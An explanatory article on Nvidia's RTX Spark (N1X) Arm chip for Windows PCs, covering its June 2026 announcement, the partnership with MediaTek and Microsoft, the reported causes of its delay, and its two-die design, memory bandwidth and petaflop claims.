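# RTX Spark (N1X): Nvidia's Arm Chip for Windows PCs

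## What did Nvidia, Microsoft and Arm announce?

RTX Spark is a computer chip that Nvidia announced on June 1, 2026. It is also Nvidia's brand for the Windows laptops and small desktops that PC makers build around the chip. The chip combines an Arm processor, which Nvidia developed with the Taiwanese company MediaTek, with Nvidia graphics hardware, and it runs Windows without a processor from Intel or AMD. The first laptops went on sale on October 16, 2026.

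Nvidia started out making graphics chips for PCs and became the world's most valuable company by selling chips for AI data centers. In Windows PCs it long supplied only the graphics, while Intel or AMD nearly always supplied the main processor. Microsoft's 2012 Surface RT tablet was an exception, with an Nvidia Arm chip, the Tegra 3 (Thurrott, 2026). It ran Windows RT, a slimmed-down version of Windows 8. With RTX Spark, Nvidia again supplies the main processor, this time for machines that run full Windows and come from most of the large PC brands.

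### Processors, graphics chips and agents

A PC's processor, or central processing unit (CPU), runs the operating system and most programs. It has a small number of fast cores, each able to work through long, varied sequences of instructions. A graphics chip, or graphics processing unit (GPU), has thousands of simpler cores that do the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. Engineers developed this design to draw 3D scenes, but it also suits AI models, because running a model consists mostly of multiplying and adding large tables of numbers. CUDA is Nvidia's software platform for running general-purpose computation on its GPUs, and much AI software depends on it.

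Powerful laptops usually have a separate processor and graphics chip, each with its own memory. RTX Spark is a system on a chip (SoC), which combines the two in one package along with most of a computer's other functions. Its processor and graphics share a single pool of memory, known as unified memory. This matters for AI because a model runs well only if it fits in memory that the graphics hardware can reach quickly. With unified memory, the graphics hardware can use a large share of the machine's total memory, which is usually much more than the fixed amount on a separate graphics chip.

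Arm and x86 are instruction sets, the basic commands a processor understands. Intel and AMD build their PC processors for x86, and a program written for x86 does not run directly on an Arm chip. Tech Wire Asia (2026) describes the market Nvidia was entering: Intel and AMD dominate Windows laptops, Qualcomm sells Arm-based Snapdragon chips for some of them, and Apple has used its own Arm-based processors in Macs since 2020. Microsoft makes a version of Windows for Arm chips, called Windows on Arm. It includes Prism, which translates x86 programs for Arm as they run, a technique called emulation.

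A local model is an AI model that runs on the user's own machine instead of in a data center. An agent is an AI program that carries out tasks by operating software and files. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia unveils RTX Spark Superchip for laptops and desktop PCs* (2026) describes how Nvidia expects agents to work on a PC. The user gives an instruction in ordinary language, and the agent sets itself goals, uses other programs, and checks and refines its work, perhaps unattended overnight. It may use local models, cloud models or both.

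### From the teaser to the first sales

On Friday, May 29, 2026, the Windows and Nvidia accounts on X both posted "A new era of PC" followed by the numbers 25.0528 and 121.5990. Arm, the British company behind the instruction set, posted the same message a few hours later, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Computex 2026 Keynote Live Coverage* (2026). The numbers are the coordinates of the Taipei Music Center, where, as NDTV (2026) noted, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was about to give a keynote.

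Pavan Davuluri, the head of Windows at Microsoft, also hinted the same day that "something new", though not a new version of the operating system, was coming for developers at Build, Microsoft's conference the following week. The trade press had followed rumors of the chip and its delays for about a year, and ServeTheHome ranked it among the industry's worst-kept secrets. On May 30, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that Microsoft's Surface line and Dell would both have Nvidia-powered PCs. It also reported that Microsoft saw agents that work on the user's own machine as a new opportunity after its first attempt at an AI PC, the Copilot+ PC of 2024, suffered a long delay and security worries over its main feature, Recall.

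Huang took the stage at 11 a.m. on Monday, June 1, at GTC Taipei, an Nvidia event that runs alongside Computex, the city's annual computer trade show. Microsoft's announcement is dated May 31 because it was still 8 p.m. on Sunday on the US Pacific coast.

Huang turned to personal computers late in the program, after speaking at length about data centers and presenting Nvidia's new server processors and a software kit for business agents. In a short history of the PC, he said Windows had succeeded by separating programs from the hardware beneath them. He said the next operating system would be the old one with large language models added, and that agents would replace applications. *Jensen Huang says Nvidia is ‘reinventing the personal computer’* (Chan and Wu, 2026), an Associated Press report, quotes him as saying that Microsoft and Nvidia "are going to reinvent the PC". The two companies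 had by then worked together for three years, according to the Reuters story in ARY News' *Nvidia launches new chip to bring AI directly to personal computers* (2026).

Huang showed three kinds of Windows machine: RTX Spark laptops, a compact RTX Spark desktop, and the DGX Station for Windows. The compact desktop could sit at home and run an agent around the clock, "meter free", meaning without a bill from a cloud provider for each task. The DGX Station is a far larger deskside computer for developers. It uses a different Nvidia chip, the GB300, and is not part of the RTX Spark family. In Nvidia's recap of the speech, Huang compared the change to the phone becoming the smartphone, and said that a household's AI computer would in time seem more like R2-D2 than a PC. Nvidia also promised successors to RTX Spark in 2028 and 2030 on a roadmap slide, presenting the chip as the first of a line.

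Microsoft held its Build conference in San Francisco on June 2 and 3. It had already shown its own RTX Spark laptop, the Surface Laptop Ultra, because Build coincided with Computex, according to Engadget's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026). Huang joined Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella's keynote by video from Taipei. Cristiano Amon, the head of Qualcomm, also appeared, as Microsoft was adding Nvidia as a supplier of Arm chips while keeping Qualcomm. The new hardware at Build was the Surface RTX Spark Dev Box, a small desktop for developers, which TechRadar's *AI is now useful* (2026) listed among the machines that would use the chip.

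In June, Nvidia said only that RTX Spark PCs would arrive "this fall". By early September it had confirmed October, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia RTX Spark laptops, desktops arrive in October from six manufacturers* (2026). Roach's *Pre-orders are live on Nvidia RTX Spark devices* (2026) reported that preorders opened on October 7, from $2,599, with the first deliveries set for Friday, October 16. Hunt's roundup that day, *Planning to buy an RTX Spark laptop?* (2026), included models from Microsoft, Asus, Dell, HP and MSI. When the laptops went on sale, Windows Central's *RTX Spark laptops are officially here* listed AntOnline among the first retailers to sell them.

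### Who supplies what

Nvidia supplies the Blackwell-generation graphics hardware and the connection between it and the processor. It also supplies CUDA for computation, the RTX features for games and 3D work, and OpenShell, a program for running agents under rules the user sets. In the keynote, Huang emphasized that all of Nvidia's software runs on the chip, including specialist tools for biology and seismic surveys.

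Credit for the processor is less clear-cut. In its press release of June 1, Nvidia (2026) calls it an "NVIDIA Grace CPU", after a name it also uses for server processors, and states that MediaTek "collaborated" on the design. MediaTek (2026) claims a good deal more. Its list of contributions covers:

- the processor cores' assembly and their cache, the small fast memory beside them
- the controller that manages up to 128GB of unified memory
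- power management
- wireless connections
- the work of fitting all the parts together in one package

Both companies have an interest in stressing their own share, so outside evidence helps. TechInsights' *NVIDIA GB10 Superchip CPU Analysis* describes the processor in the GB10, a close relative of RTX Spark that Nvidia put on sale in 2025, as a MediaTek design. Grace is best read here as a brand name for a processor largely designed by MediaTek. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces the chip.

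Arm supplies the instruction set and ready-made designs for the individual cores, which it sells under the name Cortex. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Officially Enters PC Market* (2026) identifies the faster half of the cores as Arm's Cortex-X925. Nvidia and MediaTek still had to decide together how many cores to use and how to connect them and supply them with data and power. *Arm-based NVIDIA RTX Spark is redefining PCs for the agentic era* (Bergey, 2026), a statement by an Arm executive, divides future PCs into efficient machines for everyday work and "extreme performance" machines for AI, games and content creation, and puts RTX Spark in the latter class.

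Microsoft had to alter Windows for this hardware, and *Introducing a powerful new chapter for Windows PCs* (2026) lists the changes. Windows now assigns work to the processor's cores according to the task, so reading email and running an agent use them differently. It also lets the graphics processor use more of the unified memory than before, so larger models can run locally. Microsoft tuned Prism for the chip and added protections to Windows that identify agents and limit what they can access. OpenShell relies on those protections. Over the two years before the launch, Microsoft and Nvidia worked with software companies to get more programs ready for Arm.

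Nvidia named six brands for the first RTX Spark PCs: Microsoft Surface, Lenovo, HP, Dell, MSI and Asus. It said that machines from Gigabyte and Acer would come later. Microsoft's May 31 announcement listed the Surface Laptop Ultra, the Asus ProArt P14 and P16, the Dell XPS 16 Creator Edition, the HP OmniBook X 14 and OmniBook Ultra 16, the Lenovo Yoga Pro 9n and the MSI Prestige N16 Flip AI+. Most of the makers pitched their laptops at people who edit video, draw or model in 3D for a living. Nvidia told reporters to expect more than 30 laptops and about 10 desktops in all, according to Tom's Hardware.

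### RTX Spark, N1X, N1 and GB10

Several names for closely related hardware are in circulation, and two products have "Spark" in their names.

| Name | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| RTX Spark | Nvidia's brand for the chip and for the Windows laptops and small desktops built on it |
| N1X | The model name of the chip in the first RTX Spark machines |
| N1 | The name reported for a lesser version |
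| GB10 | The Nvidia and MediaTek chip of 2025 from which the N1X descends |
| DGX Spark | Nvidia's small Linux desktop for AI developers, which contains the GB10 |

Nvidia still uses the name N1X, which was known from rumors before the launch. Notebookcheck's *Nvidia N1X officially confirmed to arrive as the RTX Spark* (2026) described it as an internal codename that the RTX Spark brand had replaced. But Huang used it on stage, saying that a computer with the N1X "can run every piece of software ever created by humans", as quoted by Choi and Jeong (2026) in a Korean financial newspaper. Nvidia's product page also uses "RTX Spark N1X" for two versions of the chip, one with slightly fewer processor and graphics cores, so a buyer cannot tell from "N1X" alone which version a laptop contains.

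The details of the N1 come from a leak, which describes a chip with far fewer cores than the N1X and at most 64GB of memory. OC3D's *Nvidia N1 and N1x Laptop chip Specifications Leak* reported the leak but warned that the names were unconfirmed. Nvidia did say at the launch that lesser versions would follow, according to Notebookcheck.

Huang had added to the confusion in a webcast before the DGX Spark went on sale, when he said a new Arm product "called N1" would go into the DGX Spark "and many other versions of products like that". Tom's Hardware concluded that the GB10 and the N1 chips were identical. HotHardware wrote after the launch that the N1 chips are fundamentally similar to the GB10, but come in different configurations and are tuned for the lower power of a laptop. ServeTheHome's reporter, watching the keynote on June 1, could not tell whether the chips differed at all.

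### What Nvidia promised

Nvidia made the following claims in its press release, more than four months before anyone could buy a machine. Later sections test each claim.

- The chip delivers 1 petaflop of AI performance, which is a million billion calculations per second. Nvidia's *RTX Spark* (2026) specifies that the figure is for FP4, a four-bit number format that lets AI models take less memory and run faster, at some cost in precision.
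- It has up to 128GB of unified memory.
- It can run language models of 120 billion parameters with a context of 1 million tokens. Parameters are the numbers that a model acquires in training, and a rough measure of its size. A token is a piece of text, often a word or part of one, and the context is the amount of text that the model can take into account at once.
- It plays big-budget games at 1440p, a picture of about 2,560 by 1,440 dots, and at over 100 frames per second. Nvidia's figure assumes the use of DLSS, its software that has AI enlarge a smaller picture and can also insert extra frames between those that the graphics hardware draws.
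- The laptops have "all-day battery life". Nvidia gave no number of hours. Microsoft repeated the phrase with a footnote: it rested on internal tests of pre-release machines, and battery life varies significantly with use and settings.

The press release also makes smaller promises. Owners would be able to edit 12K video, which is several times finer than the picture on a 4K television, and work on 3D scenes that take up 90GB of memory. Adobe was rebuilding Photoshop and Premiere, its photo and video editors, to run AI and graphics work up to twice as fast on the chip. The thinnest laptops would be 14 millimeters thick, and the lightest would weigh three pounds. Nvidia also told reporters that the machines would perform about as well on battery as when plugged in. Tom's Hardware noted that buyers already expect this of Apple's laptops and of other Windows machines with Arm chips.

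## Why did the chip arrive later than expected?

The RTX Spark machines are the first computers with an Nvidia main processor to run full Windows. Axios and other outlets described them as the first Windows computers with such a processor, but Ars Technica's *Nvidia RTX Spark comes to Windows PCs with Arm CPU, RTX GPU* (2026) pointed out that Nvidia's Tegra chips had already run several tablets with Windows RT. These included Microsoft's Surface RT, the Asus VivoTab RT and the Lenovo Yoga 11.

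### The first attempt

The Surface RT went on sale on October 26, 2012, the day Windows 8 came out. Its main weakness was that its software, Windows RT, could not run programs written for x86 and had no translator like today's Prism. Tom Mainelli of the research firm IDC named this as part of Microsoft's problem, according to Burt's *Nvidia, Asus Pile on Microsoft Over Windows RT* (2013). In July 2013 Microsoft cut the tablet's price by $150 to $349 and took a $900 million charge. The bank UBS estimated sales at only about a million, according to eWeek's *Nvidia CEO Teases Surface RT 2* (2013).

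Nvidia suffered as well. Its Tegra revenue in the second quarter of 2013 was 71 percent lower than a year earlier, though the company attributed part of the fall to a change of chip generation. Without naming Windows RT, Huang told analysts that one important platform had not done "as well as we, or frankly anybody in the industry, had hoped". Asus gave up on Windows RT that August. Nvidia kept working on a second Surface RT, but Tegra later largely disappeared from consumer devices. Until RTX Spark, every Arm PC of the Windows 10 and Windows 11 years used a Qualcomm processor.

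### Qualcomm's head start

Microsoft chose Qualcomm in 2016 to lead the move of Windows to Arm. In 2021 the technology site XDA Developers reported that the arrangement was exclusive and would expire "soon". TechSpot's *Microsoft reportedly has an exclusivity deal with Qualcomm for Windows on Arm* noted that Microsoft had never announced such a deal. Microsoft's public position was that anyone could build a chip for Windows on Arm.

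The first report of an Nvidia PC processor came in October 2023, in *Nvidia to make Arm-based PC chips in major new challenge to Intel* (Nellis and Cherney, 2023). Two sources said that Nvidia had begun designing one, and one source said that it could be on sale as soon as 2025. Two sources also said that Qualcomm's exclusive period ran until 2024 and that Microsoft was encouraging other companies to enter the market after that. Nvidia, AMD, Arm and Microsoft declined to comment.

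The end date of Qualcomm's exclusivity deal remains uncertain. In May 2025 the German publisher heise still called it an open secret that only Qualcomm's chips could run Windows on Arm, and it could not find out when that would change. The deal may explain why Nvidia had no such PC before 2025, but nobody has shown that it delayed the N1X after that.

Huang's later account fits the Reuters report well. In June 2026 he said that the project had taken three years with Microsoft and two and a half with MediaTek, as quoted in PC Gamer's *CEO Jensen Huang says Nvidia is too busy with the 'gigantic project'*. Work with MediaTek must therefore have begun around the end of 2023. The first date in circulation, 2025, was optimistic from the start because it left two years at most to design the chip, test it and get Windows and its programs ready. Reuters' *Exclusive-MediaTek designs Arm-based chip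 for Microsoft's AI laptops, say sources* (2024) noted that even experienced companies typically need well over a year to build and test an advanced chip.

### The expected dates

Nvidia gave no public date for a Windows chip before June 2026, so the N1X was late only relative to leaked dates. In January 2025 Nvidia unveiled the GB10 in the machine that became the DGX Spark. When an analyst asked about the new processor, Huang said "obviously we have plans" but that he would have to wait to explain them, according to *Nvidia CEO says company has plans for desktop chip designed with MediaTek* (Nellis, 2025). He named the N1 in a webcast that September but gave no launch date. At a party in Taiwan early in 2026, he promised low power consumption and excellent performance but again gave no date, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang Tips Hand On N1 AI PC Chip Plans*.

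Most of the leaks came from companies in the supply chain through two Taiwanese papers, DigiTimes and Commercial Times, and English-language sites then repeated them. 3DTested's *Nvidia and Mediatek's AI CPU may not see mass rollout* (2025) and Windows Central's *NVIDIA-powered Windows on Arm laptops may finally be launching in 2026* (2026) reported DigiTimes' forecasts, and TrendForce's *NVIDIA and MediaTek Reportedly Delay N1X Processor Launch* (2025) reported Commercial Times' forecast. 3DTested's *Nvidia's N1/N1X chips leak once again* (2026) quoted a date that The Wall Street Journal got from people close to Nvidia's suppliers. Notebookcheck's *Nvidia N1X ARM APU reportedly suffers from software issues* (2026) reported another date from Moore's Law Is Dead, a well-known leaker of chip news.

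Two outlets did their own reporting. Reporters in Taipei questioned PC makers for heise online's *Computex research* (2025). SemiAccurate, an American chip news site that keeps its details for paying subscribers, followed the project for more than a year. Its *Nvidia Pulls A PR Stunt For The GB10/N1X ‘Release’* (2025) was the first of these reports to name the right event.

| Date of report | Source | Expected debut |
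|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Nellis and Cherney | 2025 at the earliest |
| Spring 2025 | DigiTimes, in 3DTested | Unveiling at Computex in May 2025, large volumes only in the second half of 2026 |
| May 2025 | heise online | Not in 2025; perhaps at CES, the Las Vegas electronics show, in January 2026 |
| July 2025 | Commercial Times, in TrendForce | First quarter of 2026 |
| October 2025 | SemiAccurate | Computex in June 2026 |
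| January 2026 | DigiTimes, in Windows Central | First quarter of 2026, with three more versions in the second |
| Early 2026 | The Wall Street Journal, in 3DTested | First half of 2026 |
| February 2026 | Moore's Law Is Dead, in Notebookcheck | Second quarter or summer of 2026, possibly August |

Nvidia did not unveil a Windows chip at Computex 2025 or CES 2026. DigiTimes wrongly predicted an unveiling in 2025, but correctly predicted that buyers would see few machines before the second half of 2026. By January 2026, it had changed its forecast to a date that was too early. Even the latest guess in the table, August, was two months before the first sales on October 16. Nvidia eventually announced a release for "this fall" and met that schedule.

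SemiAccurate's forecast was good, but its other reporting may be unreliable. The same article called the upcoming DGX Spark release a sham, with fewer than a hundred machines, none of them working properly. Days later, Nvidia and partners including Dell, Asus, MSI and HP put the machine on general sale.

### Faults in the chip

The most specific explanation for the delay is a fault in the display controller, the part of the chip that sends a picture to the monitor. In May 2025, four months after the unveiling, heise's reporters saw many DGX Spark machines on show at Nvidia's event in Taipei, but none running in the demonstration area. A source told them that the GB10 could output only one resolution, and not one that monitors normally use. Developers can use a DGX Spark over a network without a monitor, but a laptop needs a working screen. The reporters estimated that a corrected design would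 take at least six months. Several other sources, who didn't know the reason, told them to expect the N1X to be delayed by about that long.

SemiAccurate gave a different account of the repair. Demerjian (2025), in *Nvidia’s CPU dreams hit another delay*, wrote in July that Nvidia had fixed the first big problem without changing the silicon, but that a new one had then appeared. Tom's Hardware, in *Nvidia's new consumer desktop PC chip reportedly delayed well into 2026*, interpreted this fix as an update to the chip's built-in software. Commercial Times reported the same month that Nvidia was assessing a new version of the chip. Just before the launch, Demerjian (2026), in *Nvidia Finally ‘Launches’ N1X/GB10 At Computex*, also reported problems with power delivery and said that the chip had missed its power and performance targets.

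Nvidia did not confirm any of this. In speeches around Computex 2025, Huang said that the GB10's two linked halves had worked at the first attempt and that mass production would start. But the DGX Spark slipped from its announced date of May 2025 to October 15. heise online later blamed the delay on design errors in the chip.

TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart, has since found dates on both halves of the GB10. *NVIDIA GB10 Superchip (from DGX Spark) Floorplan Analysis* (2026) reports the year 2024 on the graphics half, in a DGX Spark of the kind Nvidia sold. TechInsights' *Technical Report* (2026) reports the date August 28, 2024 on the processor half. Both dates are earlier than the reports of a fault, so they fit SemiAccurate's account of a software fix better than a redesign of the chip. However, a small correction to the chip need not change the marking, and the N1X in the laptops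 may differ from the GB10 that TechInsights examined.

The display trouble itself was probably real. In its review of the DGX Spark, ServeTheHome reported a garbled picture on some 1440p screens and couldn't get ultrawide monitors to work. This fault is much milder than the one heise heard about, since the machine worked with other screens.

### Windows and its programs

In July 2025, DigiTimes and Commercial Times reported that the chip was late partly because Microsoft had not finished a new generation of Windows. Tom's Guide's *Nvidia N1X CPU delayed once again* speculated that this might be Windows 12. That April, SemiAccurate's *More woes for that upcoming Nvidia chip* (Demerjian, 2025) had accused Nvidia of falsely blaming Microsoft, but by October the site was also reporting a delay caused by Microsoft.

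Microsoft did not release Windows 12, but it did prepare a special release for new chips, Windows 11 26H1. Windows Latest expected the N1X to come with it in *NVIDIA prepares multiple Arm-based chips for 2026 and 2027* (2026). By June 2026, according to heise online, the release was running on all the laptops on sale with Qualcomm's Snapdragon X2, so the lack of a base version of Windows cannot explain the last few months of the delay. The same heise online article cited reports that Windows still had serious problems on Nvidia's chip.

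An early version of the chip could evidently run Windows long before the chip's release. In July 2025 a result for an N1X appeared on Geekbench, a public database of speed tests, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Huang says upcoming DGX Spark systems are powered by N1* noted that testers had already tried the chip on Windows. But a chip can start up and finish a benchmark before it is ready to sell. In February 2026 Moore's Law Is Dead still described many bugs, and said that neither Microsoft nor Nvidia seemed in a hurry to fix them.

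Of all the reported causes, software has the best support: the silicon dates from 2024, and the software work that the companies describe was still going on in June 2026. The companies have also come closest to explaining the chip's late arrival when discussing software. Huang did not admit to a delay, but after the keynote he said that Nvidia had to prove that existing x86 programs worked "fantastically", and that games had to run with their anti-cheat software switched on. He called this work "really, really hard". *I spoke to Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang about RTX Spark* (Tom's Guide, 2026) quotes Nvidia staff as saying that anti-cheat software written for Arm was "one of the biggest challenges", and reports that they were still working on it with developers. Microsoft's list of changes to Windows for the chip also supports this explanation.

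### Demand and memory

The July 2025 reports also blamed a weak market. TrendForce's summary of Commercial Times said buyers were slower than expected to accept Windows on Arm, while DigiTimes cited weak demand for laptops in general. DigiTimes added that Nvidia would therefore sell to businesses first and turn to consumers when demand recovered. Six months later, it reported that consumers would come first. No company confirmed either plan. A weak market might put Nvidia and the PC makers in less of a hurry, but it would not by itself stop a finished machine from going on sale.

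A shortage of memory chips is an even weaker explanation. The chip had already slipped by July 2025, and the reports from that month do not list the shortage among the causes. Ma and Liu's *Nvidia to Delay New Gaming Chip Due to Memory Chip Shortage* reported that the shortage delayed another Nvidia product, a graphics chip for gamers. Early in 2026, HotHardware mentioned the shortage as an obstacle to the N1X's success with buyers, not as a reason for its delay.

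### What rivals sold in the meantime

AMD was the first to benefit from the delay. Its Ryzen AI Max+ 395, also known as Strix Halo, combines a processor and graphics with up to 128GB of shared memory, of which the graphics can use 112GB. The chip does not run CUDA natively, but AMD had no competition in fairly affordable machines of this kind until the DGX Spark arrived, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's DGX Spark AI mini-PC goes up for sale October 15*. The DGX Spark is a desktop that runs Linux, and Nvidia had no competing chip in Windows laptops for another year.

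Intel released Panther Lake, its new generation of laptop processors, and Tom's Guide's *Nvidia slips, Intel wins* (2026) argued that Nvidia's absence eased the competitive pressure on Intel. Qualcomm's second generation of Windows chips, the Snapdragon X2, reached shops before Nvidia had sold its first.

PC makers may also have missed a sales season. SemiAccurate reported that Dell had counted on volume production from June 2025 for its autumn range, which Dell has not confirmed. An unreleased Dell laptop with an N1X did appear in a shipping manifest around the start of 2026, and Lenovo exposed several N1 and N1X models through an internal portal before the launch, according to Sweezy in *NVIDIA, Microsoft And Arm Hint That A New Era Of PC*.

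The delay also affects the chip's successor. In January 2026, DigiTimes expected that successor, the N2, in the third quarter of 2027, less than a year after the first RTX Spark laptops eventually went on sale. Nvidia's June roadmap puts the next chip in 2028.

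## How is the chip built, and how is it related to the DGX Spark?

The RTX Spark chip has two pieces of silicon, called dies, in one package. One die holds the processor and the memory controller, and the other holds the graphics. The GB10 in the DGX Spark has the same layout, which Nvidia described in a 2025 talk at Hot Chips, a yearly conference for chip designers. The slides by NVIDIA (2025) are the main public source on the design. Outside testers have since measured the GB10 in finished machines, and their results differ from the slides only on the size of a cache.

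### Two dies from two companies

The slides label the processor die "S-die" and the graphics die "G-die". The two lie side by side on a thin layer of wiring, an arrangement called 2.5D packaging. TechInsights' *NVIDIA GB10 Superchip (from DGX Spark) Advanced Packaging (Chiplet) Analysis* (2025) identifies the method as TSMC's CoWoS-R. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Outlines GB10 SoC Architecture at Hot Chips 2025* (2025) called the GB10 technically the most advanced Blackwell product yet because TSMC makes both dies on a 3-nanometer process. TechInsights found that the processor die uses the N3E variant of that process.

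MediaTek designed the S-die, which contains the processor cores and the chip's connections to memory, USB devices, monitors and PCI Express (PCIe), the standard link for drives and add-in cards. Nvidia designed the G-die, but HWCooling's *GB10 or N1X?* also lists two Nvidia blocks on the S-die, the logic that prepares the picture for a monitor and the interface to the G-die. The display fault that heise online's source described in May 2025 could therefore have come from either company's work.

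The GB10's memory controller is on the S-die, so Nvidia depended on MediaTek for a part that largely determines how fast AI models run. HWCooling had expected to find it on the graphics die, as in AMD's Strix Halo, because graphics hardware needs the most data. According to the slides, the companies modeled in advance how the graphics would load MediaTek's memory system. They also ran their hardware designs and software together on test systems that imitated the chip.

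At Hot Chips, Nvidia repeated Huang's earlier statement that the chip worked on the first attempt. ServeTheHome identifies that first version as A0.

### The processor

The processor has 20 cores, ten Cortex-X925 and ten Cortex-A725, according to Arm. At Hot Chips, Nvidia said only that they were ready-made Arm designs. The X925 is a large core for demanding work, and the A725 is a smaller one that saves space and power. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia DGX Spark review* points out that Nvidia's data center chips use a different family of Arm cores, Neoverse, although Nvidia uses the name Grace for both processors.

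Chips and Cheese's *Inside Nvidia GB10's Memory Subsystem, from the CPU Side* reports tests on a DGX Spark. The CPU has two clusters, each with five large X925 cores and five small A725 cores. The A725 cores run at 2.8 GHz, and the X925 cores reach 3.9 GHz in one cluster and 4 GHz in the other. Chips and Cheese wondered whether it would have been better to put the large cores in one cluster and the small cores in the other. Windows or Linux could then keep light work on the small cores more easily and let the large-core cluster slow down or switch off.

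The X925 core dates from 2024, before RTX Spark, and MediaTek used a single one in its Dimensity 9400 phone chip, according to Android Authority. *RTX Spark Features Altered Cortex-X925 Cores* (Sohail, 2026) describes a comparison of die images by the YouTube channel Geekerwan. The cores in RTX Spark are smaller than the one in the Dimensity 9400, and their power wiring resembles that of the newer Dimensity 9500. Geekerwan suspects that MediaTek and Nvidia made these changes so that the cores could hold high speeds for longer, but the images cannot show how much the changes help.

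The GB10 has several levels of cache between the cores and the main memory:

- Each X925 core has 2MB of its own level 2 cache, and each A725 core has 512KB.
- Each cluster shares a level 3 cache. Nvidia's slides give 16MB for each cluster, but Chips and Cheese found 16MB in one and only 8MB in the other.
- A further 16MB, the system-level cache, serves the whole chip. The processor and the graphics can exchange data through it without using the main memory.

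Tom's Hardware also lists 8MB for the smaller level 3 cache, so the slides are probably wrong about the chips in retail DGX Sparks. Chips and Cheese is almost certain that the designers made this cache smaller to save silicon.

The GB10 takes 113 nanoseconds to fetch data from main memory, while AMD's Strix Halo takes more than 140. Chips and Cheese suggests that placing the memory controller on the same die as the cores may contribute to this advantage.

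### The graphics

The full graphics die has 6,144 CUDA cores, which are simple arithmetic units, arranged in 48 groups of 128. Each group also has tensor cores, which multiply the tables of numbers in AI models, and a ray-tracing core, which calculates how light travels through a 3D scene. The die also has hardware for encoding and decoding video. It appears to the operating system as a card in a PCIe slot, according to ServeTheHome.

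The desktop GeForce RTX 5070 graphics card has 6,144 CUDA cores as well, which explains why many articles compare the two. Nvidia's slides give the GB10 31 teraflops, or 31 trillion calculations per second, with ordinary 32-bit numbers. A CUDA core can do one multiplication and one addition in each clock cycle, so the figure implies a clock speed of about 2.5 GHz:

6,144 cores × 2 calculations × 2.52 billion cycles per second ≈ 31 trillion calculations per second

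heise online's *Nvidia's N1X processor* gives the same 31 teraflops for the RTX 5070. But that article, written before the launch, warned that the N1X would be significantly slower because a combined chip has much less power available and must run at lower clock speeds. An early entry in the Geekbench database showed the N1X graphics at 1,048 MHz, which would yield only 12.9 teraflops. heise online did not treat that reading as final. It does illustrate how much the result depends on clock speed, and therefore on how much power a laptop allows the chip.

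### The memory and the link between the dies

The graphics die has 24MB of cache, half as much as an RTX 5070. As heise online's *Nvidia publishes details of the powerful GB10 combination processor* explains, data not in this cache has to come from main memory through MediaTek's die. It crosses NVLink-C2C, Nvidia's connection between the dies, which carries about 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s).

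At the launch, Notebookcheck gave this 600 GB/s figure as RTX Spark's memory bandwidth, which is actually half that. Nvidia's slides describe the 600 GB/s as "aggregate" bandwidth, which most likely means the sum of both directions. Each direction would then carry about 300 GB/s, just enough for the GPU to read from memory at full speed.

The memory's own bandwidth follows from two numbers, the width of its connection and the rate of transfers. The GB10 and the N1X use LPDDR5X, a low-power type of memory. In the GB10 the connection is 256 bits wide, which is 32 bytes, and Nvidia's slides allow up to 9.4 billion transfers per second:

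32 bytes × 9.4 billion transfers per second ≈ 301 GB/s

The DGX Spark runs its memory more slowly than the slides allow, at 8.533 billion transfers per second:

32 bytes × 8.533 billion transfers per second ≈ 273 GB/s

Nvidia and PC makers quote 300 GB/s of memory bandwidth for RTX Spark. In *DGX Spark vs RTX Spark*, a discussion on Nvidia's developer forum, one user suggested that the new machines might have faster memory than the DGX Spark, citing a report in The Verge that Asus lists LPDDR5X-9400 for its ProArt P16. This is more convincing than another user's suspicion that the companies rounded up the DGX Spark's 273 GB/s, because LPDDR5X-9400 gives almost exactly 300 GB/s. The Verge also mentions LPDDR5X-9600 in Asus's RTX Spark range, which would allow 307 GB/s if the chip runs it at its rated speed. The 9400 memory gives about 10 percent more bandwidth than the DGX Spark has, and the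 DGX Spark's GB10 chip could already handle memory of that speed.

### What the petaflop figure means

Nvidia advertises 1 petaflop (1,000 teraflops) for both the GB10 and RTX Spark, more than 30 times the 31 teraflops above. Most of the difference comes from using the tensor cores and much shorter numbers.

The number format is NVFP4, Nvidia's version of FP4. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so NVFP4 gives each small group of numbers a shared scaling factor to limit the loss of precision.

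The figure also assumes sparsity, meaning that many of the numbers in a model are zero. If the zeros follow a fixed pattern, the tensor cores can skip half of the multiplications. Nvidia counts the skipped multiplications as performed, which doubles the figure. Most models lack this pattern unless a developer prepares them for it. Tom's Hardware calls this a "pretty narrow use case" and the petaflop "mostly marketing".

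Without sparsity, the chip's peak falls to about 500 trillion calculations per second at four bits. As a rule of thumb, doubling the length of the numbers halves the rate, so the peak should be roughly 250 trillion at eight bits and 125 trillion at 16.

Nvidia's slides label peak performance inconsistently. They list 15 petaflops for the data center version of Blackwell and label the figure "dense", meaning without sparsity. They list 1,000 trillion operations for the GB10 with no such label. Without sparsity, the GB10's peak is about a thirtieth of the data center chip's, rather than the fifteenth these figures suggest.

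RTX Spark also comes in a version with 5,120 CUDA cores. At the same clock speed, it would reach about 830 trillion calculations per second with sparsity and a little over 400 trillion without. Nvidia advertises "up to" 1 petaflop for the whole brand, and the "up to" allows for these lower speeds.

### Unified memory against a graphics card

Unified memory gives the GPU more capacity but less bandwidth than a separate graphics card would have. The desktop RTX 5070 is a useful comparison because it has the same number of CUDA cores.

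| | RTX Spark (largest version) | Desktop RTX 5070 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Up to 128GB, shared with the processor | 12GB, for the graphics only |
| Memory bandwidth | About 300 GB/s, shared with the processor | 672 GB/s, for the graphics only |
| Graphics cache | 24MB | 48MB |

A model with 120 billion parameters needs about 60GB for the parameters alone in FP4, which uses half a byte for each. They fit in an RTX Spark machine with 128GB of memory, but a graphics card with 12GB can hold only a fifth of them. The PC must keep the rest in system memory and either have the slower CPU do that part of the work or send the data to the card over PCIe.

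Nvidia says NVLink-C2C has five times the bandwidth of a full-width PCIe 5 connection, according to TechInsights. That puts PCIe at about 60 GB/s in each direction, a fifth of the speed at which RTX Spark reads its own memory.

For a model that does fit on the card, the RTX 5070 has the advantage because it has more than twice the bandwidth. A language model has to read most or all of its parameters for each token it generates, so bandwidth largely determines how fast it responds. Tom's Hardware notes that generating images and video depends far more on computing power than on bandwidth, which suits RTX Spark's design better.

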